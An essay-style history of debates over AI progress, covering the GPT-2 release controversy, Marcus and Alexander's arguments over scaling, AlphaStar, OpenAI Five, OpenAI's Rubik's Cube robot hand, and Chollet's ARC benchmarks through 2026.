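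In their GPT-2 paper, Alec Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI described existing systems as "narrow experts" and said they wanted more general ones. They therefore tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. To get a summary, for example, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article and had the model continue the text. People on the internet often use this abbreviation to introduce a summary. GPT-2 also set records on several tests for language models.

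| Test | Previous record | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 63.7% | 70.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA | 59.2% | 63.2% | over 95% |
| Children's Book Test (common nouns) | 85.7% | 93.3% | 96% |

A Winograd schema tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system must say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-2's score was roughly halfway between that and human performance. LAMBADA tests whether a system can predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read all of it.

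Specialised systems were still far better than GPT-2 at translating, summarising and answering questions. OpenAI admitted that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On popular subjects such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text about half the time. It sometimes changed the subject abruptly or wrote about fires burning under water.

### The argument over the release

OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Many headlines were less cautious. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so a wave of stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* described the embargo as routine, but said an accurate headline would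 have been that OpenAI had improved a text generator. Mitchell called one of the headlines "overwrought", but also wrote that comparing an older text generator with GPT-2 was like comparing a dripping tap with Niagara Falls.

Some researchers blamed OpenAI for the fuss. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University mocked its "puffy press release" in a post carried by Zeus News, and Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia accused OpenAI of hype on Twitter. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the next day, Howard (2019) pointed out that the critics were making two separate complaints. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity.

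Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an existing model. But every layperson he had talked to was amazed by it, and he argued that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that something can be done at all. He was right to separate the method from the result, because GPT-2 did things no earlier text generator could, even though building it didn't require much invention.

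He couldn't decide whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2. He estimated that another group could train a copy for about $100,000, so withholding the model would give the public perhaps a couple of months to prepare. A foreign government could still build its own for a disinformation campaign, but many of the people who might work on defences could not.

The estimate held up well. By August, when OpenAI released a version half the size of the full model, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent programmer who replicated the model, and describes the work in *Addendum*, also decided not to release it. OpenAI cited a Cornell University experiment in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had helped select GPT-2's articles, so the experiment tested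 what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 rather than what GPT-2 could do alone.

OpenAI also reported that programs for detecting machine-written text were right just over 90% of the time or somewhat better, and that a useful one would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time. It will catch 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger was evidently smaller than the headlines had suggested, but the concern was reasonable and OpenAI had done some work to test it.

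### Dreamers and skimmers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued within a week of the announcement that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence. A machine learning researcher had objected that it only blended up the internet and served the result. Alexander thought people do this too, but blend more finely. In his example, a careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a more careful one changes a few words, and the most careful keeps only the idea, which is no longer called plagiarism. He thought GPT-2 wrote its battle scenes from a general concept of a battle scene, as a person would, but less well.

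Alexander (2019), in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, argued that a system can't model language without also modelling the world. Given one sentence about Legolas and Gimli, two characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and followed the battle with stirring speeches. But it also wrote that Gimli had been in the middle of the fighting without taking part, and it was inconsistent about whether there was one Ring or two. This reminded Alexander of dreams, in which the brain keeps making predictions without sensory information to correct them. He admitted that he didn't fully understand the neuroscience, and suggested more simply that any weak prediction machine may sound like this.

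Sarah Constantin, a blogger with graduate training in mathematics, drew a different conclusion from the same samples. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) wrote that GPT-2 could pass for human with "humans on autopilot". The samples looked entirely normal to her when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she noticed that a unicorn with a "distinctive horn" had four horns a sentence later, and that the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for mistakes.

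Constantin inferred that writing in a fluent style takes no reasoning. She suspected that machine learning was good at effortless pattern recognition but that explicit reasoning was generally beyond it at the time. Alexander saw GPT-2 as a weak version of all of human thought, whereas on her account it was a good version of one part. Her evidence was informal, and OpenAI had picked the samples. But her explanation better explains why GPT-2 wrote in the style of a competent adult yet made mistakes that few children would make.

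### Marcus's trophies and cookies

Marcus replied to the enthusiasts in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He praised GPT-2 for writing grammatically, staying on topic and handling typing errors. It could also predict that someone who grew up in Athens would speak fluent Greek, though nobody had given it a list of cities and languages. OpenAI had not built in any grammar or any knowledge of objects, space or time, so Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the idea, which he traced to the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience.

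Marcus thought the idea that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence had failed the test. When he gave it a prompt about two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 made the total five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each. Told that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, it concluded that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost. From "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", it concluded that A was bigger than B. It scored about 20.6% on his trial benchmark. LeCun had attributed the counting mistakes to a lack of training with numbers, but Marcus found similar mistakes about people, places and causes.

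GPT-2's output also changed from one run to the next. Marcus gave it a prompt saying that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi was in Greece, then had it complete a sentence about the man's language. It produced "Greek", then "Latin", then "Coptic Arabic". Some of this variation arises because the program picks words at random. If the model gave Greek a probability of 60%, the program would still print something else in about four runs out of ten. Somebody who understood the prompt would be nearly certain of Greek, so Marcus was right to call the model unreliable. But one wrong answer doesn't show that it had learned nothing about the question.

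Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told the *New Yorker* that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding". Readers understand many sentences they could not have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. Predicting that a number comes next in the sentence about trophies is also not the same as working out what happened on the table.

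This last example supports Sutskever's argument. Predicting that *some* number comes next doesn't require counting the trophies, but a model that reliably predicts "three", and the right total in any similar sentence, has done something very much like counting. It will also have a lower loss, so training favors it. Marcus had a stronger point about what training would achieve in practice, since 40 gigabytes of text had not been enough to teach GPT-2 to add one to two. He took this as a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

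### Marcus against his younger self

Around the same time, the blogger nostalgebraist accused Marcus of forgetting his own theory. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus had surveyed 21 neural networks that modelled the English past tense and concluded that the ones closest to using variables and rules worked best, sometimes without their designers noticing the resemblance. Yet in September 2019 Marcus objected that deep learning had no "direct way" of handling compositionality, though by his own theory an indirect way would be enough.

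Nostalgebraist thought that GPT-2's sentences were evidence against this complaint. They were nearly always grammatical, even with long chains of clauses, and their verbs agreed with their subjects. Steven Pinker had said that such a model would forget how a sentence began and finish it inconsistently, but GPT-2 seldom did this. Nostalgebraist argued that linguists should be excited because they had learned something important: either GPT-2 has compositionality in some form, or a machine can master a great deal of language without it. Marcus's old experiment with copying binary digits did not count against GPT-2, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text.

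One reader objected that compositionality concerns meaning, not grammar, and that GPT-2 couldn't say how many legs a dog has. Nostalgebraist answered that *The Algebraic Mind* had treated grammar and meaning as equally in need of structure. That is a good answer to Marcus, but GPT-2's grasp of meaning was still poor. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a response to the essay, lists things people can do with an idea they understand, such as defining it or explaining it in their own words. The discussion includes an example of a single sentence in which GPT-2 both favours and opposes recycling because it doesn't help the environment.

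About a year later, nostalgebraist withdrew part of the argument. OpenAI's scaling studies had made it more plausible that older kinds of network would write as well as GPT-2 if they had enough data and compute, so the transformer might not be specially suited to language. Nostalgebraist also admitted exaggerating how closely the transformer resembled what Marcus had wanted in 2001. Marcus had hoped for networks with a lot of built-in knowledge about language, and a transformer has almost none. These corrections did not affect the claim that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language. Nostalgebraist remained unconvinced by scaling, however, and wrote another long essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, in July 2021.

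### Running the prompts again

GPT-3, released in 2020, was 116 times as large as GPT-2. Gwern, a writer who experimented with both models, called it "qualitatively different" because it could pick up a new task from a few examples or an instruction in the prompt. Marcus and Ernest Davis were unimpressed. In *MIT Technology Review* that August, they reported that GPT-3's output had included the death of a person who drank cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, and a suggestion that a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

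In *My Bet*, published in June 2022, Alexander described what he saw as a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple questions it gets wrong, and a bigger model soon gets them right. To show this, Alexander gave Marcus's GPT-2 prompts to the latest version of GPT-3.

| Marcus's prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus another | Five | Three |
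| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 | 4 |
| What happens if you drink a bottle of hydrochloric acid | You get sick of it fast | You will probably die |
| Where your keys are after you leave them in a pub and go home | In a little tower in England | In my purse |
| The language of someone who grew up in Mykonos | Creole | Greek |
| The language of someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey | Spanish | Spanish |

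Alexander judged five to seven of the nine answers he tested to be correct. He blamed some of the remaining failures on the wording. For example, Americans rarely tell each other in English that they speak fluent English, so a speaker from Trenton who mentions a language probably means Spanish. When he asked for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3's answer was English. He also paired each of Marcus's questions with a similar one, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published questions.

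Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvements but not new mistakes. Because the model chooses words randomly, even an unchanged model will also get some of its old failures right on a second try. If GPT-2 answered such questions correctly roughly 20.6% of the time, as on Marcus's benchmark, it would get about two of the nine right (9 × 0.206 = 1.9). GPT-3 did much better than that, and Marcus accepted that it was the better model.

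The second comparison is weaker. Alexander gave the 2022 version six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and scored it at 4.5. But when Davis tried the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found only a modest improvement, with fewer absurd answers but some new mistakes. Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made mainly by training GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers. The gain is therefore poor evidence for Alexander's view that making models larger solves these problems.

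In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer had risen, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the systems still had no inner model of the world, only more data about how people use words. He offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning, though it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make it fail.

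### What would count as an answer?

Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he agreed that GPT-4 would make mistakes but denied that mistakes show a method to be a dead end. GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain's equivalent at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. GPT-3, at a thousandth of that size, reasoned badly but better than GPT-2, and he argued that its mistakes hardly proved a brain-sized model would fail.

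Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. One child is a small sample, but people don't generally think that five-year-olds lack a part of the mind that adults have. In Soviet studies, researchers told peasants in Uzbekistan that all bears in snowy places are white and that a certain island was snowy. Asked what colour the island's bears were, the peasants declined to say because they had never been there. Alexander guessed that people build logical reasoning out of layers of pattern recognition, through effort and schooling. If so, larger networks might build it too. He put the chance that he was right at close to 50%.

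The two men therefore disagreed less about what GPT-3 could do than about what its errors meant. Marcus took them as evidence that a component was missing, while Alexander took them as evidence that it was still developing. A list of errors is consistent with both views, and so, as Alexander acknowledged, is a list of corrected errors. Someone could have fixed particular blunders made by ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords, without making it intelligent.

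A reader called Vitor proposed a clearer test. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could not draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them, and Vitor thought such failures would be extremely hard to fix. He and Alexander bet $100 on five complicated scenes, such as a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could draw three of them within ten tries each. Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but this proved premature. About two years after that, *Checking in on Scott’s composition image bet with Imagen 3* found that a Google model could draw all the scenes except the raven with the key.

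Alexander claimed the win again in July 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that the models had met the terms of the bet but denied that they had mastered compositionality. Five pictures can't show such mastery, but the result refuted a specific forecast about what these systems would be unable to do, which neither side had done by trading prompts.

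Marcus's published questions were no better at predicting lasting failures. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered 15 of the problems that had exposed GPT-3's weaknesses. GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training, but that can't explain its successors' results on new problems. In 2026 mathematicians were using GPT-5.4 Pro, a descendant of the model that couldn't conclude that A is bigger than C, to work out the first proofs of new theorems.

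In that sense, GPT-2 was clearly a step towards general intelligence. The systems that now reason best still begin by learning to predict text, and none of them needed a built-in grammar. A bigger GPT-2 might not have been enough, though, given how much post-training contributed. Teaching models to reason before they answer fits Constantin's account rather well, since it adds something like concentration to fluent writing.

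Marcus could still turn out to be right about reliability. Alexander has opened a prediction market titled *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* One participant wrote that OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, was impressive and useful but "still very easy to trip up". Others argued over which errors should count, and whether to exclude those caused by the way a model splits words into pieces.

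## What did victories in games and a robot hand show?

The exchanges over GPT-2 dragged on partly because the participants disagreed about what a right answer proved. Games looked like a better test because a program either wins or loses. In 2019 two programs beat professionals at popular competitive video games, and a robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube some of the time. All three systems relied on reinforcement learning and on amounts of practice that would take a person centuries or millennia. Critics mostly accepted the results but disputed what they meant. That November François Chollet developed such objections into a general theory of intelligence and published an accompanying test.

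### AlphaStar and the speed of its clicks

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see what the other is doing without sending units to look. At any moment a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions, compared with about 250 in Go. On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in private matches the month before. It won all ten games, although TLO was not playing the alien race he specialised in.

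According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the network first learned to imitate recorded human games. Versions of it then played one another in a league for 14 days, and each gained up to 200 years of playing experience. DeepMind used a league because in StarCraft, as in rock-paper-scissors, no single strategy is best. A program that practises only against its latest self may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back without getting better.

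DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that AlphaStar won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster.

Many players didn't believe DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar played within human limits. Boing Boing quoted one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, who wrote that it was "very obviously breaking" them. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the recordings to check. In the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar, MaNa's fastest five seconds ran at 615 actions a minute and AlphaStar's at 495. But MaNa was switching between groups of units early in the game without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar was fighting the battle that probably decided the match, and every order was precise. Professionals playing each other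 typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, while AlphaStar had a burst of nearly 500 in every game it won against MaNa.

Bursts like these barely change an average. Five seconds at 495 actions a minute is about 41 actions, while a ten-minute game at AlphaStar's average for that match, 180 a minute, would contain 1,800. A program can therefore average fewer actions a minute than a person and still act much faster when it matters.

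Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. AlphaStar also saw every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. In a live exhibition game, MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera, after finding a mistake it kept making with its units. That version had trained for only seven days, so the loss doesn't show that the camera made the difference. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind said in an added note that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than either player's. Young, in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called the program remarkable but said its developers had "overstated their accomplishment", a criticism that DeepMind's note largely supports.

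DeepMind gave a better reply in October. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described a version of AlphaStar that used a camera and played anonymously on the public server. DeepMind's second post called *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the new speed limit as 22 actions in five seconds. Each of these could count as up to three actions on the game's own counter, so the limit allowed as many as 792 a minute by that measure. AlphaStar's averages were far lower. Playing one of the three races, it averaged 183 effective actions a minute against 174 for people, but it peaked at 571 and they peaked at 873. With the race it played fastest, it peaked at 823 and people at 4,166. Vinyals and colleagues also found, in a smaller experiment, that loosening the limit made AlphaStar slightly weaker. TLO, who had helped to set the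 restrictions, said that playing against it felt fair.

After 44 days of training, the new version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players when playing each of the game's three races. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put it in the top 0.15% of the European server's 90,000 players, or about the top 135. DeepMind was now claiming less, with much better evidence. It had not tested whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could find and exploit a weakness, as MaNa had in January.

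AlphaStar also depended heavily on imitating human players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of them. In the smaller experiments, a version that learned without any human games had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's own "very easy" opponent.

### OpenAI Five and 40,000 years of practice

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. On 13 April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it the first AI system to defeat world champions at an esport. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions from the program, so the harm from an early mistake may not appear until much later.

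The match used a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could play with or against only 17 of them, so OG could not use what it knew about the other 100. OpenAI had also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit, and had written fixed rules for some of the program's tasks, such as the order in which to buy equipment. OpenAI replied that it had left out the items to avoid extra technical work, and that the program would probably have played better without the fixed rules. Both statements are plausible, but OpenAI retired the program without trying the full game.

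A more serious objection was how much OpenAI Five had practiced. It trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 used a year later. OpenAI estimated that it played for the equivalent of around 40,000 years. If a person needs 10,000 hours to become an expert, that is about 35,000 times as much practice.

Some of that training was wasted. The game's publisher kept changing the rules and OpenAI kept changing the network, so the team transferred the old weights into each new version and continued training. After the match, it trained a second network from scratch on the final version of everything. This took two months and a fifth of the compute, which would still have been thousands of years of play. The new network beat the old one in over 98% of their games.

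To check whether so much practice against itself had left OpenAI Five with strange weaknesses, OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and only 29 teams beat it. That percentage includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, but without them it is still 99.0%. On this evidence, OpenAI Five was not brittle, at least within the game it had trained on.

Berner and colleagues expected the same methods to work on any contest between two teams if computers could run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once. Many games meet that condition, but very little of ordinary life does, because nobody can run that many copies of a real setting such as a hospital.

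### The hand and the cube

In October OpenAI tried to transfer skills learned in simulation to a physical robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, to control a five-fingered hand, and then connected it to a real one.

No simulation gets friction, springiness and worn tendons exactly right. OpenAI therefore started with one simulated hand and cube, then varied the simulation more and more as the network improved, changing the size of the cube, the friction and even the strength of gravity. A network that can cope with all these variations cannot depend on any one setting, so it may also cope with the real hand.

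The team tested this on the easier task of turning a block to match a picture, counting successes in a row up to a maximum of 50. A network trained on variations that people had chosen averaged 42.5 in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. The best network trained with the new method averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand. OpenAI's network from the previous project had once scored 18.8 on the real hand but now scored 4.0, presumably because the team had since altered the equipment. These results illustrate the failure outside the training data that Marcus complained about, which the new method greatly reduced.

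For the cube, the team made ten attempts with each version of the system.

| System | 15 face turns | 26 face turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of training, cube with sensors | 0% | 0% |
| Much longer training, cube with sensors | 30% | 10% |
| Longest training, cube with sensors | 60% | 20% |
| Longest training, cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The best results used a cube with electronics inside that measured how far each face had turned, so the cameras only had to work out the cube's position and orientation. With an ordinary cube, slightly modified so that cameras could read it, the hand never finished the harder sequence.

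The hand could have been reliable at each step and still had low success rates, because the full sequence took 43 steps. It could turn only the top face easily, so it also had to flip the cube over. If each step worked 97% of the time, the hand would have a 51% chance (0.97²²) of completing the 22 steps of the easier test and a 27% chance of completing all 43. The harder test was also close to the worst case, because it required 26 turns and almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer. But with only two successes in ten attempts, the true success rate on that test could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

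The best-known objection came from Marcus, who pointed out that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had worked out which faces to turn. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, others replied that the robot could have learned this part too with more training. That may be true, but the robot hadn't learned it. A better reply is that Akkaya and colleagues had said so themselves. They used the algorithm because software already solved that part easily, and they described the problem as one of "sensing and control". Somebody who read only the title could easily have thought that a network had learned to solve the puzzle, so the charge of exaggeration applies to the title but not to the rest of the paper. The system was also roughly the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted, since it used symbols to solve the puzzle and a network to control the fingers.

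The hand could adapt to new conditions, which nobody would expect from Marcus's list of weaknesses. Its weights were fixed once training ended, but the network had a short-term memory, which it used to adjust to the particular hand and cube. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds each. It slowed down again when the team erased its memory. When they disabled a joint, it failed more often at first and then partly recovered. The real hand could still make several turns with some of its fingers tied together, or while somebody prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, though the team didn't measure how well. But the hand was still doing the task it had trained on, and 13,000 years of practice with a cube had not prepared it for a different task such as tying a shoelace.

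### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Researchers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more practice, but the resulting skill doesn't show how well the system would handle something new. He defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much a system can learn to do from a given amount of knowledge and experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a similarly titled dialogue about his theory, quotes him as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output.

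His formula is long, but for one task it comes down to this:

I = (S × G) / (P + E)

S is the skill the system reaches. G is the *generalisation difficulty*, which runs from 0, when practice covers everything in the test, to 1, when practice doesn't help at all. P is the system's *priors*, the useful knowledge it starts with, and E is the useful information it gets from experience. The full version averages the result over many tasks and many ways of teaching each one.

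Suppose two programs learn the same game equally well, so S is 1 for both, and G is 0.6. The first starts with a lot of hand-written advice (P = 0.5) and needs a lot of practice (E = 2.5), so it scores 0.6 / 3, or 0.2. The second starts with less advice (P = 0.3) and needs little practice (E = 0.3), so it scores 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. They would draw in a tournament, but the second is five times as intelligent on this measure. If the first program's owners tripled its practice and raised its skill by half, it would win the tournament, but its score would drop to 0.9 / 8, or about 0.11.

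Under this formula, a system also gets no credit for memorising. If the test contains only situations from practice, G is 0, so the score is 0 however well the system does.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for AlphaStar or for a person, because Chollet defined them using the length of the shortest computer program that does a job, and no general method can find that program. The definition is useful mainly as a list of what a fair comparison has to control for, though it leaves out computing power and energy, which Chollet discussed separately. One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right, since someone who learns slowly but reaches deep conclusions would score badly on the formula, and few people would call them stupid.

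### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical answer was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver then gets a new "before" and must draw its "after" exactly. In one puzzle, the "before" grids have green lines on a black background, and in the "after" grids every black area that the lines enclose has turned yellow. Most people see the rule at once and can apply it to a larger grid with shapes they haven't seen.

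The design controls for the quantities in the formula. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next, and three examples provide very little experience. The puzzles use no language and require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number and an inside, which people have from early childhood. He wrote a thousand puzzles and kept 200 secret. He thought no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, looked able to approach the test.

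This held up for several years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored only about 5% in 2024. Language models improved greatly at most other tasks in those years, so this was good evidence that making them bigger did not by itself help them learn new rules from a few examples.

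In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, called the result a breakthrough. Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | about 20% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
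| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 24.0% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Leading AI models | 0.26% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100% |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it as a response to systems that had beaten the first version by using more computation. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, so they score lower than the largest models might. The best entry of 2025 reached 24.0% at 20 cents a puzzle, and ARC Prize announced the result under the words "New ideas still needed". Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% a year later.

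ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reports that people can solve every game. Leading AI models scored 0.26% when the benchmark came out on 25 March, according to ARC Prize (2026), and about five months later one of them had an almost perfect score.

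Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depend on the set-up. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test prevented its model from keeping its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes two scores. In the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the company's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard test with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on that test and 100% with OpenAI's software. OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because human players can remember their thinking from one move to the next. The standard score is still the fairer way to compare companies, and GPT-6.2 Astra's gap of about 30 points shows how much an AI system's ability can depend on the ordinary software around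 the network.

These games also measure efficiency directly, by counting actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI Five, by contrast, needed tens of thousands of years of play to master one game. But the action count excludes Astra's earlier training on an enormous amount of text and many problems. In Chollet's formula, any of this training that helped would belong under P or E. The games avoid language so that such training shouldn't help much, but nobody knows how well that works.

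### Symbols in the winning systems

Chollet expected in 2019 that a successful ARC solver would search for a short program that turns each "before" into its "after", which was a good guess. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which copies of a language model write such programs, test them and revise the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model records confirmed rules and failed guesses in files. The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards.

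Symbolic systems on their own have done less well. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This modestly supports hybrid systems, especially when budgets are small.

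ARC Prize noticed that OpenAI's Astra, a leading model, wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. These closely resemble the variables and rules that Marcus had long argued abstract reasoning requires. But Astra's network had learned to write the symbols itself, whereas OpenAI had put a symbolic reasoner beside the robot hand's network.

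### How Chollet's views moved

Chollet became more optimistic about AI as the scores rose, though he kept his definition. In June 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention away from other research and the leading companies had stopped publishing. That December, he called o3's result a surprising and important jump and accepted that the model could adapt to tasks it had not seen, but he still denied that it was AGI. In 2025 he told Patel that his estimate of the time remaining until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five.

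He therefore expected too little from language models, if a model that reasons at length before answering still counts as one. But he correctly said, while GPT-4o was failing his puzzles, that making the models larger would not be enough.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that ARC now tests a talent for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet never claimed that passing it would amount to AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and treats each version of the test as a measure of the remaining gap. After o3, Chollet proposed that the gap will have closed when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

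His team plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test for the "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, a low AI score will no longer show the kind of gap Chollet described.

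## Was a new AI winter coming?

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the robot hand were expensive research projects that yielded no product to sell. Filip Piekniewski, the blogger who had forecast in May 2018 that a new AI winter was coming, saw such spending as a symptom of a bubble. His forecast went further than the claim that progress was slowing, because a field's funding does not always follow its progress. He expected the technology to disappoint, most visibly in driverless cars, and the boom to collapse as a result.

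### Signs of a collapse

Piekniewski did not know when the winter would come, how deep it would be or what would follow it. He relied on early signs, some of them slight. He noticed that LeCun had given up running Facebook's AI research to become its chief AI scientist, and that leading researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France, in his view to secure grants. He called this "body language" and took it to mean that the big companies were losing interest. Andrew Ng was also tweeting less, down from 0.80 times a day in 2016 to 0.26 in the first months of 2018. But Ng had tweeted only 0.32 times a day in 2015, just before AlphaGo's victory, so this measure would have pointed to a winter then too.

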